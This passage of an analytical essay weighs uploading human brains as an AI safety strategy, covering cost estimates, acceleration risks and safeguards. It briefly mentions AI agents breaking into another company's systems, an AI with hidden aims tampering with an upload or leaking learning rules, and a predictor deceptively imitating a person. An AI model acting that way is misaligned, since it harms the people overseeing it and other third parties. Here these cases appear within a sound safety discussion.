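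Resetting an emulation can only restore the character it had when the testers saved it, so any damage present then will return with every restart. The scheme also relies on copies who accept deletion, and Shulman notes that a copy who cared about her own survival would prefer to escape. Bostrom and Shulman later wrote that an AI able to give informed consent should not work without giving it. It is doubtful that an altered emulation with amnesia could give such consent, and its supervisors would have a strong interest in believing that it had.

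Resetting also erases what an upload has learned. With a reset every subjective year, a thousand years of thought would be split among a thousand copies who each worked for one year and were connected only by notes. The notes would have to be good enough for each copy to continue the work, but a copy who read eight hundred years of her own conclusions might well be persuaded by the ones her supervisors wanted to prevent.

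The technique could be dangerous even if it worked perfectly. Shulman points out that a government could staff its army, bureaucracy and police with copies of one reliable person, enough to assign one to each of the other residents. Regular resets would keep the copies' loyalties from changing. The government could use the copies to uphold a liberal constitution or to make a dictatorship permanent.

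Like Shulman's plan, the plan for a limited AI has people use something they don't fully trust to make something they hope to trust, relying on their own checks in between. If the AI's first emulations were poor, the project might need both plans in succession, with those emulations helping to make better ones. People would have to catch the serious mistakes at each stage.

### Safeguards after the handover

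A project could upload several people and have them watch one another. Feygin and colleagues suggest uploading a team at once in case one of them behaves badly. Shulman describes a version for rival states, in which each contributes copies of its own people to a joint inspection team and any member can alert the outside world.

The members need to be uploads of different people, because copies of one person share her weaknesses. Bostrom and Shulman warn that an attacker could experiment on one copy until he found a way to manipulate her, then use it on all the others. Uploads of different people would still share any error in the uploading method. They would also share an interest in more computing power and freedom, so biological people would want some inspectors of their own.

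Changes to uploads could also be slow and reversible. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a saved earlier version of an upload could observe the effects of a later change and approve or veto it. They advise against making many permanent choices early, especially ones that might remove the wish to reverse them.

Consulting an earlier version of the upload seems the most useful of these safeguards, because she knows what she valued before the change and nobody has to write it down. She might be too strict, just as a twenty-year-old might veto much of what she will believe at sixty. A later version who is much cleverer and knows exactly how she thinks might also persuade her too easily. Her veto works only if somebody other than the later version controls the computer.

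These precautions take time. They are realistic during a moratorium or for a project with a long lead, but a project in a close race would probably drop them.

### Whether a person is still the better bet

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) argues that brain simulations need only be safer than the other routes to general AI to be an improvement. It also mentions a workshop that rated emulation as potentially neuroscience's most useful contribution to AI safety, but the least feasible. On this view, drift and self-modification are serious problems for uploads, but an AI could have the same problems and, unlike an uploaded person, may never have cared about anyone.

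People who agree that uploads would be safer than superintelligence from machine learning can still think uploads are not nearly safe enough. In one online exchange about MIRI's strategy, both participants ranked a moratorium first, uploads second and superintelligence from machine learning third, but one thought uploads might delay a catastrophe by only a few years.

Because an upload starts out human, one who went partly wrong might still keep some people alive and treat them tolerably. But people are capable of sadism, and an upload who lost her compassion while keeping a desire to dominate others could be worse than an indifferent machine.

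*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* rejects the comparison, arguing that people can't rely on agents of unverified safety to make other agents safe, however intelligent they are. It raises this concern equally about uploads and AI. The objection is fair when applied to giving uploads control of the world, but weaker when applied to asking them for research that other people can check, since people already use the work of human researchers, whose safety is also unverified.

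There is also a case for skipping the handover and relying on the AI. Engineers can copy a language model, restore it to an earlier state, test it in staged situations and record every number inside it. They can do the same to an upload, but each hour of testing costs far more and may harm a person. They can also produce a new version of a model without anyone dying, and they can retrain a model that fails, whereas retraining the volunteer would be brainwashing. And if the AI has passed enough tests for people to trust it with the volunteer's brain, people might reasonably ask why they don't trust it with the safety research too.

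This doesn't settle the matter, because engineers can inspect all the numbers in a network without knowing what most of them do. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems despite all the testing their makers could do. People know far more about what other people want, how they deceive and what tends to corrupt them.

But that knowledge comes from people who have bodies and neighbors, live at ordinary speed and eventually die. It should apply well to an upload who runs at near human speed for a few years, among other people and without changing herself. It would be much less useful for predicting an upload who had spent a thousand years improving her own mind, and by then people might have more experience with the AI.

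## Whether the research would speed up other dangerous AI

An uploading project could do harm through what it discovers along the way, even if its AI stays obedient and its uploads turn out well. Long before anyone can run a whole person, the project will have partial emulations, which are working models of some part or aspect of a brain. AI developers might use these, or the methods behind them, to build a machine that learns as well as a person but doesn't care about people. *Whole brain emulation*, a profile of the field by the career adviser 80,000 Hours, gives this as one reason to doubt that faster emulation research would be good.

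This worry came up in early workshops on uploading. One participant reported that everyone there wished uploads could come first, but nobody could see how to make them without developing brain-inspired AI along the way.

### Partway to a human brain

*The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) compares three ways of reaching general AI: inventing the algorithms from scratch, borrowing principles from the brain, and emulating a particular person. Bostrom had argued in *Superintelligence* that borrowing from the brain is the most dangerous. Brain-inspired AI would be messier than AI built from scratch, so its makers would find it harder to give it the values they wanted. Unlike an emulation, it also wouldn't inherit compassion and the brain's other safeguards.

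Eth draws this as a J-shaped curve. As an AI becomes more like a brain, its expected safety first falls, because the design gets messier. It then rises above the starting point once the likeness is close enough for the AI to have human values. A simulation of a generic human brain lies somewhere between brain-inspired AI and an upload, so it could fall in the low part of the curve. This is a problem for the plan, because Schons expects the first human emulation to be generic.

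The curve is based on reasoning rather than data, and the end representing AI built from scratch looks worse than it did in 2017. Eth counts machine learning as building from scratch, but engineers can't interpret most of what a trained network has learned. If AI built from scratch is already messy, borrowing from the brain may not make it much messier.

Brain-inspired AI would probably come before uploads, because its makers need only the brain's general principles and can substitute their own algorithms for whatever they don't understand. An emulation has to reproduce the details of one particular brain. Bostrom concluded that it might be better to promote AI built from scratch, even if uploads would be safer. Eth preferred to speed up whatever helps emulation most, and chose tiny probes that could record chemical activity inside a living brain. He conceded that these would also help brain-inspired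 AI catch up with AI built from scratch, but he expected brain-inspired AI and uploads to arrive close together, so even a small push might change which came first.

This advice is dated. AI built from scratch is now far ahead of both, and Zanichelli and colleagues see no prospect of recording a whole mammalian brain in the foreseeable future. The ranking still matters for anyone who intends to stop ordinary AI and continue with emulation.

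### Why a half-finished project may be worse than none

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* (2026), an essay that appears to be by the researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, applies the worry to emulation research as a whole. Benson-Tilsen thinks a finished upload would probably be worth its risks, because it could make itself more intelligent and then prevent AI from killing everyone. But he argues that solving anywhere from 5 to 95 percent of the problems would be quite bad, and that a project that makes any progress will most likely end up in that range.

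In his sense, even a very accurate long-term simulation of one neuron would count as a partial emulation, if it captured something that makes human brains powerful. He expects such results to emerge gradually, because some parts of the brain are much easier to reach, measure and model than others. To avoid this, a project would need something like a scanner that produced no data for the first 95 percent of the work and then all of it at once.

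He considers several ways to avoid the problem. The project could leave out plasticity, where the dangerous learning algorithms probably are. But the emulation would then be accurate for perhaps thirty seconds, and he guesses it would be about as useful as a current language model. The project could fill the gaps in its knowledge with machine learning, but that would show AI developers how to combine pieces of a brain with their own methods. It could also try to copy the brain without understanding it. He doubts this would work, and a team that could copy a whole brain could have copied a small piece of cortex much earlier.

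One commenter on the essay said that a sensible project would begin with flies, mice and small primates, and that an emulated mouse would never get out of control however long it ran. Benson-Tilsen replied that someone else could take the mouse emulation, enlarge its cortex many times over and train it as developers train AI now. The commenter also doubted that anyone would learn much about intelligence by copying neurons, since engineers can already record every signal inside a language model and still have no theory of how it thinks.

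Benson-Tilsen replied to supporters of uploading that if an upload could do things that the best AI can't, the project must have put those abilities into a computer at some point, probably before the upload was finished. This is a good argument against anyone who wants uploads for their superior intelligence, but a weaker one against someone who wants them because they are human. An upload no more capable than existing AI might still be easier to trust, and making it might give developers little that they didn't already have.

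The essay relies heavily on a comparison with AI safety research. According to Benson-Tilsen, safety researchers who published work on how intelligent machines might function have sped up AI without finding out how to make it safe. He says a well-known paper he co-wrote on reasoning under logical uncertainty probably shouldn't have been published, for the same reason. But he gives little evidence that the speed-up happened. He also says that he is far from an expert in neuroscience and formed his opinions recently.

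### Who would use the results

Benson-Tilsen gives the company Flourish as evidence that somebody would. He says it has raised $500 million, and quotes one of its neuroscientists as wanting data for "the discovery of the core algorithm" of the brain. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) gives the same figure, at a valuation of $2.5 billion, with about a fifth of the money from Bezos.

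Flourish's stated aim, to build AI models that use much less power than language models, is less alarming than the essay suggests. The company says that a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a brain to process information. But research meant to save electricity could still uncover the brain's learning algorithm. A later version of the essay adds a second group, Astera Neuro, which it describes as having a similar plan and similar funding.

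### Keeping the findings secret

A large, well-funded project could try to keep all its research secret until the uploads were running. Benson-Tilsen thinks the research would leak. Staff take what they know to their next jobs, and rivals benefit just from learning that a method works.

Emulation research would also be hard to do in secret. According to Schons, the few hundred people who work on emulation are scattered across academic laboratories. A secret project would have to hire many of them, and their colleagues would notice when they stopped publishing. It would also have to stay secret for a long time, since even Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is about two decades away.

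Benson-Tilsen allows that secrecy might work in one case. If a company had already discovered the brain's most dangerous algorithms but had not yet turned them into a powerful AI, an uploading project would have little left to leak. The project could also use the company's discovery to finish sooner.

More broadly, he thinks that treaties, professional norms and social stigma could delay general AI considerably, partly by making researchers afraid to share ideas about how to build it. Steven Byrnes, who argued with him in the comments, thought this extraordinarily unlikely. Byrnes pointed out that basic research that might lead to cheap uranium enrichment is still legal everywhere, and that when the United States tried to put export controls on an algorithm, the controls were useless and a court struck them down.

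### Wiring maps and the source of human kindness

Byrnes agreed that a project to make true human uploads would probably do harm. But he thinks that mapping the brain's wiring would help with safety much more than it would help anyone build AI. He had argued this in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023).

His argument depends on dividing the brain into two systems. He thinks the cortex runs one large, fairly uniform learning algorithm, and that this is what an AI developer would want to copy. Neuroscientists have already published thousands of studies of the cortex, along with a detailed map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. A map of a whole brain would repeat the same patterns many times and add little. It would also capture the brain at a single moment, so it would show what an animal had learned but not how.

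The other part, which Byrnes calls the Steering Subsystem, produces innate drives such as those behind loneliness and compassion. It consists of a few thousand small groups of neurons, each with its own specific job. Researchers carefully describe about ten a year, and at that rate they would need centuries to finish. A wiring map would help them decide which groups to study first. If researchers found out what makes people kind, developers might be able to give an AI something similar. Byrnes says developers don't need this knowledge to make an AI powerful.

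Benson-Tilsen partly agreed that maps might be safer than other emulation research. But he doubted that research that avoids studying how intelligence works could explain what a very intelligent mind would end up wanting. He also distrusted the trade-off, because so many people have promised a lot of safety for a little acceleration and delivered mainly the acceleration. He compared funders to used car buyers who can't tell which car on the lot is the good deal, though there probably is one. Byrnes replied that speeding up AI should count heavily against a project but not automatically rule it out, and that somebody still has to examine each case.

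They also disagree about how much time is left. Benson-Tilsen thinks general AI is more likely than not to be over 20 years away, and admits that hardly anyone agrees with him. He would not shorten a 30-year pause to 28 years for a 0.1 percent better chance of solving the safety problem. Someone who expects general AI within five years doesn't have a pause that long to shorten, unless governments create one.

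Byrnes's distinction is reassuring about the scan, but an uploading project also needs the rules of plasticity, which a map leaves out. These rules are much closer to what he fears developers will copy.

### An estimate of less than a day

The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that spending $100 million on emulation before general AI exists would bring general AI forward by about a day. The estimate multiplies neuroscience's share of AI progress by the ratio of the investment to a year's spending on relevant neuroscience, which gives a fraction of a year.

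| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience's share of AI progress | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| $100 million as a share of a year's relevant neuroscience spending | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| How much sooner general AI arrives | 0.2 days | 0.8 days | 4 days |

The result of the calculation does not depend on when general AI arrives, because two effects cancel. A later arrival means more total spending on neuroscience, which makes the $100 million a smaller share, but it also leaves more AI progress for neuroscience to contribute to.

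The 3 percent is a judgement based on history. The memo sorts major advances in deep learning by how much they owe to brain research, and estimates that research's share at about 20 percent over the field's whole history, 5 percent over the past 15 years and almost nothing over the past five. Even famous examples are doubtful. Temporal-difference learning, a method of learning from rewards, came from psychology and mathematics, and neuroscientists found something like it in dopamine neurons nearly a decade later. If neuroscience had a 20 percent chance per decade of a sudden breakthrough that saved five years, its share would be 10 percent, which the memo calls generous.

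An AI wrote most of the appendix containing this estimate, and the spending figures are inconsistent. The memo variously gives yearly spending on basic neuroscience as $0.5 billion, $1 billion to $2 billion, and $2 billion to $4 billion. The inconsistency hardly matters, because the central result varies only from about a quarter of a day to about two days across that range.

Three other assumptions matter more. The first is that a dollar spent on emulation helps AI no more than any other dollar spent on this kind of neuroscience. Benson-Tilsen denies this, because emulation research aims at the parts of the brain that produce intelligence. He accepts that AI has taken little from neuroscience so far, but thinks this is because neuroscience hasn't progressed much. If emulation money were a hundred times as effective at producing usable algorithms, the central estimate would rise to about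 eleven weeks.

The second is the size of the project. An actual upload might cost $10 billion, also a hundred times as much. Simple scaling again gives about eleven weeks, though most of that money would be spent on microscopes and would not help researchers understand how brains learn.

The third assumption is that the average is the right measure. An average of 0.8 days could mean that AI always arrives slightly sooner, or that there is a 1 in 2,400 chance it arrives five years sooner, which would be far more dangerous during a moratorium.

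One commenter on Benson-Tilsen's essay, who is interested in emulation mainly as a way to revive preserved brains, doubted that the research would help much with either AI's abilities or its safety, because other kinds of AI are improving so fast. This is probably right in an open race, since developers who already have a working method have little reason to wait for one from neuroscience.

### When an AI does the research

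An AI that did most of the work would shorten the dangerous period. On the memo's schedule, partial emulations worth stealing would exist for roughly four to eight months before the upload, while the team tested its functional model on mice and scanned a person. By Schons's dates, a human emulation would come a decade or more after a mouse emulation.

Fewer people would need to know the secrets, too. Suppose each person with access to the functional model has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a serious leak. The chance of a leak would be about 99 percent with 300 researchers working for 15 years, but about 5 percent with 50 working for one year. The project would still employ thousands of people to build microscopes and handle tissue, but they wouldn't need to see the model.

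The AI would also make the project more likely to finish, which weakens Benson-Tilsen's main objection. Partial emulations do their harm whether or not an upload follows, so the project is worthwhile only if the good an upload would do, multiplied by the chance of finishing, is greater than that harm. If an upload would do five times as much good as the partial emulations do harm, the project needs a better than one in five chance of finishing. A capable AI might give it that chance even if people working alone could not.

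But the AI would know everything the project had discovered, and it could probably do AI research as well. The AI, or whoever controlled it, could take the rules by which synapses learn and try them in an artificial network the same day, without having to smuggle them out. This would look much like the project's ordinary work of testing its functional model. The AI might also understand what it had copied, so people's difficulty in reading a language model's signals would offer less protection.

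Deleting the AI at the handover wouldn't remove the danger, because every running upload contains the functional model. Anyone who stole a copy of the volunteer would also get the learning rules. The project would have to guard those rules for as long as any upload ran.

During a moratorium, these findings could be more useful than they are now. Governments would probably enforce it largely by monitoring big computers, and an algorithm that learned as efficiently as a brain might not need one. Benson-Tilsen regards emulation research during a ban as AI research under another name, and expects it to gradually weaken the ban. If Byrnes is right about the cortex, though, much of the information is already public, and a capable AI could search it for the algorithm without any uploading project. Inspectors would then have to monitor how every permitted AI used ordinary neuroscience papers.

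## Whether uploads are the best use of a trusted AI

An uploading project would occupy a very capable AI for about a year before the uploads could start work on AI safety, whereas the AI could start that work on the first day. Critics ask why people who trust the AI to rebuild someone's mind wouldn't have it do the safety research directly.

A trusted AI could instead do alignment research, which is work on making AI do what people intend. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* examines this alternative. He had earlier argued that people should try extremely hard to use AI labour to improve civilisation's ability to handle the alignment problem. People could pursue both plans. *Paths and waystations in AI safety* counts uploads as a possible source of labour for safety work, alongside people and AI, and its intermediate goals include both a global pause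 and automated safety researchers. But the plans would compete for the same computers and for the AI's time.

### Research that people can check

AI can already do some of this research, as Claude agents did in Anthropic's supervision experiment. People could judge the result because it came with a score. Work on many other safety problems can also be scored, for example by checking whether a monitor catches sabotage that researchers have planted. An upload has no special advantage on these problems. Mistakes in this research would also be easier to find than mistakes in an emulation, because experiments on software are quick to repeat.

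The uploading plan also requires evidence that the AI does what its users intend, even when nobody would notice if it didn't. If they have that evidence, they have already made a very capable AI safe enough to rely on, which is a large part of what they wanted from the uploads. They would still have to do the same for more capable AIs, but the AI they already trust would be a good assistant for that work.

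A supporter of uploading could answer that an AI might be reliable at neuroscience but not at designing controls for its successors, where a hidden aim would have more influence on the future. This is a fair reason for caution, but an AI with hidden aims could gain just as much by tampering with an upload who was about to become its supervisor.

### Questions that no experiment can settle

The case for using uploads is stronger for questions of value. Suppose the AI produces two workable designs for a superintelligence. One would do what people want now, and the other would do what they would want after centuries of reflection. Researchers can test whether each design works as described, but they can't determine by testing which one to build. If the AI recommends the second, nobody can check that advice. The volunteer's upload could think about the choice for years, and her answer would at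 least come from a mind that cares about people.

In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, djbinder doubts that anyone needs an upload for this, because language models trained on human writing already contain a detailed picture of human values. That picture helps an AI predict what people want, but it doesn't give the AI the same goals, just as a con man can understand his victims well without sharing their goals. An AI's judgement therefore differs from a person's.

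The difference between an upload's judgement and a living person's is much smaller. As djbinder points out, researchers can interview, survey and experiment on living people without killing them. If people's values vary widely, one upload would also be a poor sample, and uploading a representative group would destroy many brains. Nobody could check the upload's answer either. It would have authority only because it was the volunteer's, so people who couldn't verify the AI's advice would instead have to verify that the AI had correctly copied whatever in her brain produces such judgements.

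An upload therefore adds something mainly when a question needs more thought than a living person has time to give it. An upload running at five times human speed could spend five years on a problem in one calendar year. But djbinder thinks that what somebody would conclude after very long reflection is the hardest thing to emulate, speed up and check.

People's emotions and wishes often conflict, and philosophers haven't settled whether there are facts about the right way to turn them into consistent goals. If there are, an AI could in principle discover them, while an upload might lack the ability or inclination. If there aren't, people can only keep thinking until they make up their minds, and running a particular person's mind may be the only way to learn what that person would decide.

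### What an upload would cost to run

djbinder's cost estimate starts from a fairly detailed neuron model in the report by Zanichelli and colleagues and adds the long-term plasticity that the model leaves out. A simple program would update all 170 trillion synapses 10,000 times a second. It would need the equivalent of 400,000 to a million H100s, a type of Nvidia processor used for AI. But neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second, so more than 99.9 percent of those updates would change nothing. Updating a synapse only when a signal reaches it would make the whole simulation 10 to 50 times more efficient.

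Memory then determines how many processors an upload needs, because the computer has to store the state of every synapse, even inactive ones.

| Case | Memory needed | H100-class processors | Cost per hour at $2 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every synapse kept | 3.5 petabytes | 40,000 | $80,000 |
| Moderate pruning (central estimate) | 2 petabytes | 20,000 | $40,000 |
| Aggressive pruning | 1 petabyte | 10,000 | $20,000 |

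Even the central estimate assumes pruning, which means deleting the weakest synapses. Nobody has shown that a detailed brain simulation still works properly afterwards, so pruning might make the upload less faithful. The top of the range could also be too low. If the numbers that track plasticity had to be stored at full precision, an unpruned upload would need about 4.5 petabytes, or some 56,000 processors.

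To estimate how many uploads the world could run, djbinder uses a forecast that the world's total AI computing power will equal that of 100 million H100s by the end of 2027. One percent of that would support about 50 uploads, or 25 to 100 across the range in the table.

At one to five times human speed, an hour of an upload's thought would cost $8,000 to $40,000, or 40 to 200 times the roughly $200 an hour that a senior professional costs. These figures assume that the upload works every hour. If she slept and took time off as people do, each working hour would cost about four times as much, unless her supervisors kept restarting her from a rested state, as Salamon described. Some early supporters of uploading had expected digital people to be much cheaper to consult than biological ones.

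The comparison with AI is even less favorable to uploads. The processors for one upload could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, or about 200 if future models need a hundred processors each. A model can write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents, while an upload would need several hours at $40,000 an hour. The few cents cover only the finished text, and many models now generate much more text while reasoning, but the AI would still be far cheaper even if that made the memo a thousand times as expensive.

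### A thousand years of thought at five times human speed

The pivotal-act proposal calls for a thousand subjective years of thought in one calendar year. One upload running at five times human speed would need 200 years. The processors would cost about $350 million a year, or $70 billion in total. A government could afford that, but it couldn't keep the world safe for the two centuries the work would take.

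Fifty uploads could do a thousand person-years of thinking in four calendar years, but no single upload would have thought about anything for more than twenty years. A group of 250 living people could do the same amount of thinking in the same time for far less money. The uploads' main advantage is that they could all be copies of the person the project trusts most, though they would then share that person's blind spots.

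The emulation's speed is limited because every processor must finish one step before any can start the next. Each step covers a tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, so at five times human speed the processors have 20 microseconds to complete it. Updating the neurons takes about 11 of these, which leaves about nine for synapses and for messages between processors. At ten times human speed they would have only 10 microseconds, which is too short even to update the neurons.

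Simpler neuron models would let uploads run faster. By djbinder's estimate, a detailed neuron takes about 100 times as much computing as a simple one, so the 11 microseconds of computing might shrink to almost nothing. Messages between processors would then limit the speed. One message and its reply take about a microsecond, which is all the time available for a step at 100 times human speed. Simpler neurons might allow 20 or even 50 times human speed, if they were accurate enough. A thousand subjective years would still take 20 to 50 calendar years. Uploads would also need about as many processors as before, because nearly all the memory goes to synapses.

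The messages may be less of a problem than djbinder assumes. Signals travel slowly through a brain, so a processor can work on its own block of tissue for a while before it needs signals from distant blocks. This would reduce waiting but not eliminate it. Faster emulations would have to divide the brain into smaller blocks, which have more surface relative to their volume, so passing signals between blocks would make up a larger share of the work.

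Better hardware would make uploads cheaper. Even if uploads ran at five times human speed, their cost would have to fall by a factor of 40 to match a $200 professional. That would take about 11 years if the price of computing halved every two years. But AI would run on the same hardware and get cheaper too, so uploads would be no closer to competing with AI.

The cost argument would largely disappear if a mind could run on much less hardware. djbinder cites Carlsmith's central estimate, from 2020, that about 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to match the brain's abilities, which is hundreds of times fewer than the emulation would need. A program that efficient might run on about eight H100s, as some leading AI models do, if it also needed much less memory. djbinder would still expect purpose-built AI to do better, because evolution had to build the brain within the limits of chemistry,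 and much of the brain does things unrelated to abstract thought.

### Approximate uploads made by training

One way to get a program that needs less compute is to train a neural network to imitate an upload. djbinder guesses that imitating the upload's next few seconds of behaviour would take fairly little compute. But the main reason to want the upload is her long-term judgement, and learning how her beliefs change over months or years might mean first running the full emulation for that long, perhaps many times.

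The LessWrong essay *Alignment as uploading with more steps* proposes training the network on a living person instead. It makes the contrary case that work on AI safety is already a form of uploading. The only convincing example its author knows of a more intelligent agent whose goals nearly match those of a less intelligent one is a faster copy of the same person, and the author suspects there are essentially no others. An AI that tried to learn what a person wants, across every situation it might face, would need an increasingly detailed model of that person, which would eventually amount to an emulation. If this is right, an AI put to work directly on safety could succeed only by slowly uploading someone, and the critics' question would lose its force.

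This is a bold conclusion to draw from one example. Friends and parents seem to care about people without being copies of them. The author replies that parents partly shape their children's values to fit their own, and that how close two friends are depends on how well they can simulate each other. But a good assistant can serve someone faithfully while knowing only part of that person's mind, and the author concedes that an AI wouldn't need to know how a person bends her wrist when flossing. The author is very confident that a typical upload would care at least a little about the original, but calls the strongest claim, that only an emulation could be perfectly aligned, no more than reasonably plausible.

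In outline, the proposed training teaches a network to predict what the volunteer will do next, with the help of recordings of her brain. At first the recordings are so recent that they almost reveal the answer. They get older as training goes on, so the network has to work out more of her thinking for itself. Under the proposal, the network must start untrained, because one built from a large language model might begin much smarter than she is.

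The brain recordings are meant to address an objection from Yudkowsky, who compares a network that predicts a person to an alien actress. Predicting exactly what somebody will do can take more intelligence than being that person, so training might produce a powerful alien mind that imitates the volunteer. Good recordings make the prediction easier, so a plain simulation of her might predict her as well as an alien mind would. The author thinks the biggest obstacle is ensuring that the network never has to predict anything outside her, which would require a very carefully constructed environment. Getting the recordings is at least as serious a difficulty, because present methods cover so little of a living human brain.

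The method has two large advantages over scanning. The volunteer survives, so testers can keep comparing the network with her. The method also needs no functional model of neurons and synapses, so it wouldn't require an AI capable of original neuroscience. But the result would be a simulation of her, not an emulation. Some enthusiasts already make cruder copies by giving a language model a very long description of a person, and report surprisingly good results. According to the essay, such copies probably wouldn't behave like the person in unfamiliar situations.

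The author hopes copies made by the new method could speed up safety research a hundredfold, but gives no calculation for this. A trained network might avoid the speed limits of a neuron-by-neuron emulation. The author still expects ordinary AI to use the same computers better, and relies on the speed-up only if people can pause the more dangerous kinds of AI research. Without a pause, the copies would have to learn to improve themselves, which the author thinks would be very hard.

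### What a moratorium would change

djbinder also sees little use for uploads without a pause, because they would arrive too late. A moratorium would hold AI at a level where a particular person's judgement might still add something. It might also free computers that developers would otherwise have used for training. With 10 percent of the world's AI computing in 2027, a project could run about 500 uploads.

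djbinder's 1 percent chance that uploads would matter is the product of two 10 percent chances: that uploads would be useful in principle, and that, if so, governments could agree on a moratorium and sustain it.

djbinder uses this figure to judge whether to spend money on emulation now, before general AI exists. An investment of $100 million might bring the first uploads forward by 0.3 months. That would raise the chance of finishing before the moratorium collapsed by perhaps 0.3 percentage points. The estimate also assumes, generously, that finishing in time would cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. The expected benefit is

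0.01 × 0.003 × 0.1 = 0.000003

or three in a million. Because the numbers are multiplied, an error in either of the 10 percent chances changes the result in proportion.

| Chance uploads are useful | Chance of a moratorium, if they are | Both | Risk reduction from $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.3 in a million |
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 3 in a million |
| 10% | 50% | 5% | 15 in a million |
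| 50% | 10% | 5% | 15 in a million |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 75 in a million |

Both percentages are guesses. Someone who thinks only a human mind can settle questions of value might reasonably put the first at 50 percent, while someone who thinks living people can settle them just as well might put it at 1 percent.

The calculation is different for a project that starts once a moratorium is in force, because the chance of getting one no longer matters. If the project takes a year and costs $10 billion, and the moratorium would last a year on average, the moratorium has about a 37 percent chance of lasting until the uploads are ready. With djbinder's other figures, the project would reduce the risk by about 37 in a million for every $100 million spent, twelve times the return on spending money now.

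But this counts the uploads as a success on the day they start running. If fifty of them needed another year to produce anything useful, the processors would cost a further $17.5 billion, and the moratorium would have only a 14 percent chance of lasting that long. The return would fall to about five in a million per $100 million.

The project would also have to achieve more than the same AI could by spending those two years on safety research. The AI's safety research could produce results from the start, and people could still use them if the moratorium collapsed after eight months. An uploading project that ended after eight months would probably leave only some data and a few partial emulations, with its volunteer still unscanned.
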